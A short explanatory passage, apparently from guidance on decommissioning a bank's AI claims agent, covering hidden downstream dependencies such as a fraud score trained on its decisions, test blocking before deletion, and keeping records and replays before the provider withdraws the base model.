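Other systems may depend on the agent without anyone having recorded it. The complaints team's monthly report may use the agent's refusal codes, and the fraud score may be trained on its decisions. Staff can search the logs for every system that has used the agent's output in the past year, since some run only once a year. They can then block access for a few days before deleting anything, to see what fails. The fraud score needs particular care because it will keep working, but if specialists refuse fewer claims than the agent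 did, its training data will change and its results may shift months later.

The bank has to keep the run records, test results, approvals and exact instructions for as long as customers, courts or supervisors may ask about the agent's decisions. It should finish any replays it needs before the provider withdraws the base model, because after that the only evidence for most old decisions will be what the bank saved at the time. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data, on the same schedule as their base models.
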